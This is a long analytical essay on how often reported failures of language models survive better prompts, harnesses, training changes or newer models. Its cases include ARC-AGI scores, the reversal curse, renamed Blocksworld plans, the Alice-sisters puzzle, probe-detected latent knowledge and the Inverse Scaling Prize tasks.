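Greenblatt argues that the search could not have worked unless GPT-4o was learning something from each puzzle. Choosing one program out of 8,000 provides at most as much information as 13 yes-or-no answers, while picking one of the 10²⁵ ways to fill even a 5 × 5 grid with ten colours takes about 83. Random programs would practically never fit, so the model's guesses must already have been close to the rule. This is a good argument against the claim that a frozen model cannot adapt at all. It doesn't show that GPT-4o could find the rules reliably, and Greenblatt calls its learning much weaker than a person's.

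Greenblatt also spent about six days designing the procedure, which included writing the worked examples and deciding how to describe the grids. This work did not reveal the rule of any test puzzle, but it supplied a general approach to these puzzles, so the result counts as "assisted".

Test-time training also gives the model help, and it is a weaker reply to Chollet because it changes the weights, which he had complained stay frozen. Its success could even support his diagnosis. The case for saying that it *reveals* an ability is that three pairs of grids are hardly enough to teach a network what an object is, or how to count, fill and reflect shapes. But Llama 3 had already been trained on many artificial puzzles, so it could have learned those concepts from them rather than from its original training on text.

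In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small network trained from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The training data were the public training puzzles and the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The network scored 44% on the public evaluation set, close to Llama 3's 47.1%. Because it started with random weights, it had no existing ability for training to reveal. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, which would explain how such a small network could learn enough.

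Search can also solve some puzzles without a language model. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver that combines evolutionary search over programs with handmade pattern detectors and uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the set Greenblatt used. Because the sets differ, we can't infer from this result how much of Greenblatt's score came from search, but running the same solver on his 100 puzzles would give a useful baseline.

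Several other comparisons would help to separate the two readings:

- Train the model on the pairs of a different puzzle, for the same number of steps. If it then solves the original puzzle almost as often, the training cannot have supplied that puzzle's rule.
- Run the voting without the weight updates, to measure how much each contributes.
- Apply the same training to a model with an ability locked behind a password and to a model that never had the ability. If three examples restore the locked ability but don't teach the other model, a quick gain elsewhere is better evidence of a hidden ability.
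- Give a weaker model the same number of programs and the same checker as GPT-4o. A similar score would point to the search and not to the model.

On present evidence, Vakde's result makes it unsafe to infer a hidden ability from a model's success after training on ARC-AGI puzzles. The BIG-Bench Hard result is better evidence of a hidden ability, because training on ten examples raised the score by 7 points without any other practice material. But the model might still have learned the pattern from those examples during training.

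### Scores on the three versions

Models soon improved on the first version without either method. Akyürek and colleagues list scores of 82.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and 21.0% for its predecessor, o1-preview. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score in that year's competition, which limits computing power, rose from 33% to 55.5%.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, and the competition's winning system scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. In December, the start-up Poetiq got 54.0% by wrapping Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold that refined its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro got 54.2% the same month, according to figures collected by IntuitionLabs. GPT-5.2 Pro did this without such a scaffold, so within weeks Poetiq's scaffold no longer gave it an advantage.

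Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best competition score then rose to 91.25% in 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used a system built for the contest that ran without an internet connection, so the score doesn't measure the ability of a general chatbot. Faisal also mentions that a network of 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which is further evidence that training can supply much of the skill.

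ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has models play games instead of submitting a single answer. The model receives a 64 × 64 grid and a list of legal actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares how many actions the model takes with how many people took when playing for the first time, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored below 1%.

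These scores are from the semi-private games. The standard harness, the software that runs the model through a game, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
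| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The March and July figures come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal.

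### A model that kept losing its notes

OpenAI suspected the harness when GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on ARC-AGI-3. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past actions and some short notes but not the plan behind those actions. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes running the same model with its reasoning kept between moves and its older history condensed. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

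The changes let the model reread its own earlier thinking, much as a person playing the game would remember theirs, but didn't give it the rules of a game or a method for finding them. This comes closer to overturning a finding of failure than test-time training or program search does, although the model still fell far short of people. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra both ways and also found a large gap between the results.

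The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the harness too much credit. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and its history condensed, and that was on public games, where it had scored better than on the semi-private ones. Astra reached 99.9% with the same kind of help, so most of the difference between those two scores must come from the model. The harness also mattered a great deal for Astra. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter.

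ARC Prize still reports both scores. It argues that a future general intelligence should manage with the standard harness, and that using the same harness for every model makes the comparison fair. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the lower score is a poor estimate of what a model can do when it has its memory.

Harnesses written specially for these games raise the older question of how much of a score to credit to the model. Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. It reached about 99% on the public games without changing any weights. But it also reran any game that scored below 80, using another model or setting, and kept the better result, which favours lucky runs. ARC Prize listed its own harness, which it described as having maximum human intelligence built in, at 95.3% on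 the same games. A high public score can therefore reflect how well people prepared for the test.

The claim that language models cannot adapt to new problems no longer fits the standard-harness scores either. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes to rely on. Even Marcus, who had taken the Tower of Hanoi collapse as a sign of deep limits, called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though he thought its ability to model an unfamiliar world might not be robust. The games, however, have fixed rules and definite goals, which many practical problems lack.

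### Encouragement and a fresh start

Advice that contains no solution can also help agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps. In June 2026, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find out what made a hidden judge score a poem highly. The agent wrote prompts for a smaller model, which produced the poems, and could get a limited number of scores from the judge before submitting its best prompt. The researchers then changed the agent's instructions and scaffold.

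In one addition, the researchers told the agent that the task was learnable, that scores of around 9 were possible, and that a prompt scoring around 4 was far from the best. This improved the result without increasing the number of scores the agent requested. For GPT-5.5, it raised the final result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' adjusted scale. In a second addition, they gave general advice, such as comparing very different ideas and examining both good and bad poems.

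The most effective scaffolds shortened what the agent had to reread. In one, whenever an agent tried to submit, a fresh agent took over with a summary and the accumulated files. Together with the two additions to the prompt, this roughly doubled the score at every budget tested. Demanding more effort worked badly. When the scaffold repeatedly prompted agents to work harder, 13 of 15 eventually wrote that they had run out of useful ideas, with more than half of their budget left on average. Agents that had to use 95% of the budget before finishing used much of it to retest old prompts.

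The effect of the sentence about learnability is a fairly clear case of a prompt revealing an ability, because the sentence did not tell the agent what the judge liked. But it did give the agent a fact it could not have known, that a much better prompt existed. The fresh agents and summaries count as help from a scaffold. All the tests used the same kind of task with five hidden judges, so the doubling may not carry over to other work, and a person facing an unsolved problem may not know whether it is learnable.

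## Which reported failures survived better prompting?

Some reported failures have persisted despite repeated attempts to fix them with new prompts, further training and newer models. These include failures to reverse learned facts, plan with toy blocks and count the sisters in a family. More recently, researchers have studied whether models store facts that no ordinary question brings out.

### Facts learned in one direction

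Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn that B is A. They invented celebrities, so that GPT-3 could not have met the facts before, and trained it further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always had the name first and another thirty always had the description first, with 30 wordings of each. The largest GPT-3 then answered new questions about them:

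| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question gave a description, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the same set, so other sampling settings would not have reliably produced it.

The same models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, got at least 96% right.

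The difference probably comes from how training changes the weights. Training on a sentence that puts the name first makes the description more likely after the name, but doesn't make the name more likely after the description. If the fact is in the prompt, the model doesn't need a stored link, because attention lets it find the description there and copy the name next to it. Rewording the question can't create the missing link, and stating the fact in the prompt gives away the answer.

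Berglund and colleagues tried to fix the failure by varying the training settings and model size, switching to Llama, adding facts that appeared in both orders, and enlarging the training set to 40,000 documents. Accuracy in the reversed direction stayed at about chance.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents, it could name the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which the facts appeared in GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. The researchers also say that a slightly different prompt might raise the score.

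Andrew Mayne, who trains small models out of curiosity, argues in *Challenging AI Paper Claims with Practical Replication* that the format of the training examples caused the failure. By his account, the researchers put questions in the user's messages and answers in the assistant's, and chat models learn mainly from the assistant's messages. When he moved the whole fact into the assistant's messages, his model could answer in both directions. But the researchers' main experiment used ordinary sentences and a GPT-3 model without chat training, and they trained it to predict the prompt too. Mayne gives no figures, and someone would also need to check that his new training text never stated the facts in reverse order.

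Changing the training can repair much of the failure. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with its segments in reverse order. Words within a segment kept their usual order so that a name could stay intact. With invented celebrities, a model with 7 billion weights went from 0% to 99% at naming people from descriptions, and from 4% to 70% at describing people from names. The gain was much smaller when they used a version of the method on real text in the first stage of training. A model with 1.4 billion weights named a celebrity when given a parent 3.6% of the time, up from 0.9%. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) changed the training objective instead, and gained about 70 points on one reversal task with Llama.

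Reverse training shows the model the missing order, so the model's later success counts as assisted. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) challenges the original claim more seriously, because the researchers never trained on the reversed facts. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training sentences such as "Alice's husband is Bob". A model with 1 billion weights then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

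They also prove that this can work in a very simple transformer with one layer. Write W(y, x) for the weight that connects an input x to an answer y. Given a person s and a relation r, the model scores each answer y as

½ W(y, s) + ½ W(y, r)

Training on husbands raises W(Bob, Alice), but naming Bob's wife requires a high W(Alice, Bob). With only husbands in the training data, Bob's weights to all the wives are equal, so the model can't single out Alice. The added sentences raise W(Alice, Alice) and W(Bob, Bob). Training favours the simplest weights that fit all the sentences, and in those weights W(Alice, Bob) is higher than Bob's weights to the other wives. The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which is at best roughly true of real models.

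Even a successful repair may not teach a model that the two statements are the same fact. Models trained to fill in hidden words are better at reversal, but *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that they succeeded only if training had made them predict the item they later had to name. Their internal activity suggested that they stored the two directions separately. The sentences about Alice's name fit this pattern because they train the model to produce "Alice" as an answer.

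A model can also work around the problem by guessing names and checking each one in the direction it knows. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it could list actors and recall each one's mother until it reached Tom Cruise. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts and then trained it to search its memory in writing. It then combined two learned facts about as well as it did when all the facts were in its prompt. On pure reversals it did much better than chance but still much worse than with the facts in its prompt, because it often checked its guesses wrongly.

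For real facts, the gap between answering questions in the original order and in reverse has narrowed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the question reversed it. Reasoning cut this gap from 9 points to 2.

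On multiple-choice questions, reversing the question made the task no harder. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it. But the options let a model use the forward link. If the question is which band first played at the Boardwalk club and Oasis is one of the options, the model only needs to recall where Oasis first played. Many Wikipedia facts probably also appear in both orders elsewhere in the training data. Reversal now causes less trouble in practice, but the finding that ordinary training on a fact in one order doesn't teach the reverse has held up.

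### Stacking blocks under other names

Blocksworld, one of the four puzzles Apple's team used, had already been a test of planning for years. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues gave models a starting arrangement of blocks, a goal and the rules for moving one block at a time. A program checked whether each plan worked. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they reported that GPT-4 solved about 34% of 600 small problems after seeing one worked example.

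The researchers then changed the names but kept the logic the same. Picking up a block became "attack", and putting it down became "succumb". Renaming actions makes no difference to conventional planning programs, but GPT-4's score fell to about 4%. Misleading names might confuse people too, so the researchers also tried random strings of letters, and GPT-4 did no better. They took this as evidence that the model was mostly recalling text about stacking blocks rather than working out plans from the rules.

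A chain-of-thought prompt raised GPT-4's score only to about 36% on the ordinary problems and 9% on the renamed ones. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested prompts ranging from general planning advice to worked solutions for one narrow type of problem, such as building a single stack from blocks on a table. Only the very specific prompts helped much, and the benefit faded once the required stack was taller than those in the examples. Some decline is natural, since a longer plan has more steps that can go wrong, as in the Tower of Hanoi. But a model that had learned a general procedure from the examples should also have been able to use it on other types of problem. On arithmetic word problems, by contrast, a phrase that described no method had produced most of the gain.

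Reasoning models did better on these problems. In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. No earlier model had reached 5% on the renamed problems without a chain-of-thought prompt. o1-preview's score fell to about 24% on larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a well-established planning program. Renaming still lowered the scores of all the language models they tested, though less than it had for earlier ones.

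GPT-4 still failed at Blocksworld planning with the prompts people tried, but the broader claim that language models cannot plan in Blocksworld no longer holds for newer models. In 2025, names still affected performance, though less than before.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has, given how many brothers and sisters Alice has. If she has four brothers and two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. The four versions of the question differed only in the numbers, none of them above seven. The study used three main kinds of prompt: one that only specified the format of the answer, one that also told the model to think carefully, and one that allowed only a number. It collected at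 least 30 replies for each combination of model, version and prompt.

With the prompts that let models write out their working, GPT-4o averaged 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, many of them near zero. Accuracy varied widely between versions. With each of the three prompts, GPT-4 got one version right almost every time and another almost never.

The researchers also asked a different question about the same family. "How many girls are there in total?" needs the same addition, but models that had failed the original question about Alice's brother usually got it right. They could therefore read the numbers, add one and recognise that Alice is a girl, but they had trouble seeing that her brother's sisters include her. Taking a vote among many replies would not have helped on the versions with low scores, because the most common answer was wrong.

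Because results vary this much, a critic who tested GPT-4 only on the version of the problem it handled worst could publish a failure that recurred on nearly every attempt, which a defender could then claim to overturn by changing two numbers.

Researchers tried a narrower range of prompts on this failure than on Blocksworld. Nezhurina and colleagues wanted to test how models manage without examples, so their prompts contained no worked family puzzles. A few examples might have helped, since two ordinary sentences in the prompt greatly improved Chinchilla's grammar.

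Later success on the original question is hard to interpret. The question became public in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, answered all four versions correctly nearly every time. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it did badly on an unpublished version that included both. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the published question had got into its training data. They found a similar pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the original question. Their experiment shows that leakage could produce such results, but a month is very little time for a new puzzle to reach the training data of a model about to be released.

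To reduce this risk, they tested reasoning models on a less well-known version about male and female friends. These are percentages, alongside the same models' scores on MATH-500:

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends question |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
| o1-mini | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3 | 0.3 |

Reasoning models generally did much better than ordinary ones, but the accuracy of most still varied widely when only the numbers changed. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the friends question and two harder puzzles, with little variation, though the paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models whose accuracy varied widely. So the best reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025 largely no longer failed this way, unless their training data also included similar questions.

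### Answers that never come out

A model can also store information it almost never produces. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' makers and musicians' record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and generated one more by choosing the most likely token at each step. If none was correct, they added the correct answer to the list.

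They measured knowledge by whether some score ranks right answers above wrong ones. For a question q, let A be the set of right answers on the list, B the set of wrong ones, and S(q, a) the score of answer a. Then

K = (number of pairs with a in A, b in B and S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (|A| × |B|)

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 usually answered "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The list had two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

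| How the answers are scored | Pairs in the right order | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| A classifier reading the model's internal activity | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The classifier was a simple probe, trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. It detected more knowledge than any of the three outward scores did for every model and question type. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

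In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 samples. Some of these cases may be luck, since with four wrong answers on the list, a random ranking would put the right one first a fifth of the time. The overall gap is harder to attribute to luck, because it was statistically significant in all twelve comparisons.

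Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the list always included the correct answer, accuracy reached 32.0%. Much of the stored knowledge was therefore of no use to someone who could only sample answers.

This result supports half of Gwern's maxim, that sampling cannot prove the absence of knowledge. It also counts against the hope that enough attempts will bring the knowledge out. But the study used only one wording of each question and did not ask for reasoning, so its 1,000 samples were a much weaker test than 1,000 different prompts would have been.

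Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared models with their reasoning switched on and off. In 100 attempts per question, the models gave correct answers with reasoning that they had missed without it. For Qwen3-32B on one test, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Most of these questions needed no chain of deductions. Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on that test rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Rows of dots had not improved PaLM's results in 2022, but PaLM had not been trained to reason at length.

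Recalling related facts also helped. Gemini could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but did so after listing the kings in order. The method is risky because the models sometimes made up the intermediate facts. On the same test, final answers were right 41.4% of the time when all the intermediate facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false.

Even with reasoning, models can't recall some of the facts they have stored. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that led up to it, typically about 100 words. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. The researchers counted a fact as recalled only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction, more than half the time. With reasoning, these models still failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

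The passage just before each of those facts in the article works as a prompt. It is a fair prompt by the standards used here, because it doesn't contain the answer. But someone who wants the answer is unlikely to have that passage, and if they did, they would probably read the answer in the next line. So enough prompting may, in principle, retrieve many of the facts a model knows, but it fails as practical advice because finding the right prompt can require knowing nearly as much as the answer would tell you.

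### Failures next to successes

In all four cases, the model succeeds at a task very close to the one it fails. GPT-3 could name the film from the director, GPT-4 could solve some block puzzles until the names changed, and models that could count the girls in Alice's family could not count her brother's sisters. In letter counting, models often have information about the letters that their answers don't reflect. "Can't do it" is therefore a poor description of these failures, but success on a similar task is also weak evidence against them.

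Rewording the question helped little. The largest improvements came from having models write out their reasoning, especially models trained to do so, and from changing the training data.

| Finding | What helped most | State at the latest tests here |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one order does not teach the reverse | Changed training data or objective | Held up for ordinary training; reasoning nearly closes the gap for GPT-5 on Wikipedia facts |
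| GPT-4 fails most Blocksworld problems | Reasoning models | Outgrown on ordinary problems; new names still lowered scores in 2025 |
| Answers about Alice's family swing with the numbers | Reasoning models | Mostly outgrown by o1-preview; still present in DeepSeek-R1 and others |
| Models store facts that they almost never produce | Reasoning before answering | Smaller, but still present in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 |

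The Alice and Blocksworld results come from models that are now one or two generations old, so the remaining weaknesses may have shrunk further. Newer models are less likely to overturn the reversal finding, because it concerns what a training method teaches. A newer model that answers reversed questions well might simply have seen more facts stated in both orders.

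## What fraction of negative results held up?

Nobody knows what fraction held up. To find out, someone would have to list the published negative results, draw a random sample, and make a serious attempt to get the original model to succeed where it had failed. Searches of research papers posted since 2025 found no such study, but they didn't cover news or the wider web.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, collected 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. This collection is the closest thing to a list of negative results, though it also includes successes. They compared the models in those papers with the best ones available at the time, but left rerunning the evaluations to future work. The other available counts cover small, unrepresentative sets, and most don't measure the share of failures that a better prompt would remove.

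### Eleven tasks on which larger models did worse

The most clearly defined set of negative results comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 entries won prizes. The organizers tested entries on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so an entrant couldn't win just by collecting questions that one public model happened to miss. Human checkers agreed with the answer keys at least 98% of the time.

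In one winning task, Memo Trap, the model must complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to answer "fonder". Another, Redefine, redefines π as 462 and has the model give its first digit. A third, NeQA, inserts "not" into ordinary questions, so the model must choose whether a beagle is *not* a type of dog or *not* a type of pigeon.

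Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, reran all eleven tasks on four sizes of PaLM, from 1 billion to 540 billion weights, with the contest's own prompts and scoring. The largest was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. As size increased, accuracy rose on one task, fell and then rose again on six, which they call U-shaped, and kept falling on four. When they added one solved example to the prompt, three of those four became U-shaped and the fourth, Redefine, became flat.

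"U-shaped" and "flat" describe how accuracy changes with model size, not how high it is, so a count of seven reversals out of eleven, or eleven out of eleven with an example, would overstate what the models can do. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model answer 60%, 30% and 45% of some two-choice questions correctly. The curve is U-shaped, but the large model does worse than chance. A flat line at 50% means that no model does better than guessing. In six of the ten tasks that were U-shaped or flat with one example, the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest or not much better. Wei and colleagues also say that the tasks are not solved.

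The contest's organisers also reported in a 2023 paper that larger PaLM models still scored below small ones on Memo Trap, NeQA and Resisting Correction (which asks the model to copy a sentence without fixing its mistakes). They noted that the largest PaLM also scored below the smallest on Modus Tollens, a test of logical inference. That leaves three of the seven tasks: rounding numbers to significant figures, judging bets by their odds rather than their outcomes, and solving simple algebra after a run of examples that share a different answer.

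| What counts as a reversal on PaLM | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Accuracy no longer falls steadily with size, given one example | 11 of 11 |
| Accuracy no longer falls steadily with size, on the original prompt | 7 of 11 |
| The same, and the organisers report no shortfall against small PaLM models | 3 of 11 |

Where PaLM succeeds and DeepMind's Gopher failed, the verdict is "outgrown", because a larger model doesn't count as a better prompt. The contest's negative results are slightly different because they described a trend, in which accuracy fell as models grew. Testing a larger model is a fair way to check whether that trend continues. Accuracy did not keep falling on all eleven tasks, but the finding that it fell across the sizes originally tested still holds.

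Wei and colleagues suggest that performance falls and then rises with model size because each task contains an easier one that distracts the model. On the beagle question, a small model would guess because it can't process the format. A medium one would confidently pick "dog" because it can classify beagles as dogs but fails to process the "not". A large one would account for the "not". This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

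The Inverse Scaling Prize organisers ran a better test of prompting because they kept the models fixed. They gave Gopher, Chinchilla and an Anthropic model up to 72 examples per prompt. The examples improved the trend on most tasks, but didn't fix it for Redefine on Gopher, or for Memo Trap and the betting task on the Anthropic model. On the rounding task, extra examples made every model worse.

Adding written steps to the single example helped PaLM more. On Modus Tollens, it brought accuracy close to 100% at every model size. But Wei and colleagues wrote these examples by hand for each task, and some include an explanation of how to avoid the trap. The Redefine example, for instance, includes the reasoning that a sum treated as text doesn't need to be added up. Some of these successes therefore seem better classed as "assisted" than "overturned".

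GPT-4 was also uneven, scoring almost perfectly on Modus Tollens and the algebra task but worse than chance on Memo Trap. Even if we could count exactly how many of the eleven held up, the fraction would be weak evidence about negative results in general, because the organisers picked these tasks out of 99 for misleading large models.

### Old failures cited as current ones

Counting the failures that papers mention would overstate the fraction that held up, because papers often study older models. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) randomly sampled ten papers analysing pretrained language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about its weaknesses was nearly three years, compared with two years at another conference later in 2021.

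Results from slow analysis can be outdated by the time other papers cite them, though Bowman grants that such analysis is often good. In 2017, Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the altered passages. A prize-winning paper in 2020 nevertheless cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

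If ten papers cite the same failure and a newer model no longer fails that way, a reader who tallies the papers will count ten reports of a current weakness instead of one outdated failure. Researchers routinely rerun successes on each new generation of models but seldom rerun failures, so a failure can keep looking current because nobody has retested it.

Bowman didn't rerun the ten papers' experiments, so we can't tell how many of their conclusions would have changed. Some probably would have. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could easily have used instead, scored 96%.

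Papers still tend to test models that lag behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this lag with an index of overall ability on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best available when the researchers tested them, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. These figures rely on estimated test dates because most papers don't give one. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and whose models had a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so I am more confident that the lag exists than I am about its size.

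An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. The share of negative results that held up therefore depends heavily on whether one counts the experimental results or these broader claims.

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) looked at 40 studies from the year to July 2026 and found only three in which the researchers had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor model. He chose the studies for variety, so 3 in 40 is not an estimate for the whole field.

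### Opposite claims about easy and hard problems

A negative result and a positive one can both be correct even when they seem to contradict each other. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate the demands of test questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, specialist knowledge, volume of work, and how unusual the question is. GPT-4o applied the scales by following written rubrics, and its ratings agreed well with those of a human panel on a sample of questions (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

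In a supplement to the paper, they rate twelve sets of questions that people had used to argue about whether language models can reason. Five had supported negative claims, all published in 2025, and seven had supported positive ones. Here are some of them, with the approximate level of reasoning that most of their questions require:

| Test | Claim about reasoning | Reasoning level (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
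| SVAMP (simple word problems) | Positive | About 1 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | Positive | 2–3 |
| OlymMATH, easy half | Negative | Mostly 3, some 4 |
| OlymMATH, hard half | Negative | Mostly 4 |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | Negative | 4–5 |

A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output was nearly perfect on GSM8K, whose questions are relatively easy. It scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard half. A critic and an enthusiast could cite different accurate scores for this model and reach opposite conclusions.

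The supplement supports some negative findings. The USAMO problems required hard reasoning, and the models of 2025 did badly on them. The supplement gives less support to a negative result on RIMO, another olympiad test. Scores fell when the models had to write proofs instead of numerical answers, and the RIMO paper attributed the drop to weak reasoning. But writing proofs also requires more skill in expression, and the marking method had changed too.

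Zhou and colleagues also rate Apple's four puzzles. They find that the puzzles place moderate demands on reasoning, roughly 2 to 4, while the volume of work grows with puzzle size, so they attribute the collapse to volume. This fits the evidence that errors accumulate in long answers. Whether the collapse still counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on definition, since keeping track of eight disks for 255 moves could count as part of reasoning. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues also attribute to Apple's team the claim that language models "cannot reason", which is stronger than what the team concluded.

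None of this involved trying new prompts on the failed questions, so it doesn't change the count of overturned results. It does suggest that for many published failures, the scores were correct but the conclusions drawn from them were too general.

### Do the proposed fixes work?

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey the known reasoning failures along with the attempts to fix them. They don't tally how many fixes worked, but they do describe how far each kind got:

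- Extra training helps with reversed facts and with counting, but reliable counting "remains elusive".
- A model that researchers have cured of a bias in one setting, such as being swayed by the order of the options, often shows it again in another.
- GPT-3 mostly failed tests of what other people believe. GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many standard versions, but small changes to the questions still throw them off.
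- Adding checks and fixed rules for communication reduces the errors of groups of models working together. It doesn't eliminate them, and each task needs its own engineering.

The survey includes some prompting fixes, mainly chain of thought, but most of its fixes involve new training data, changes to the model's design or outside tools. Most of the successes therefore count here as "assisted" or "outgrown". I don't think this shows that prompting rarely overturns a failure. A failure that a better prompt removed within a week would probably never have entered a survey of failures, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature may over-represent some types of failure. Many of their sources also tested models that are now several generations old.

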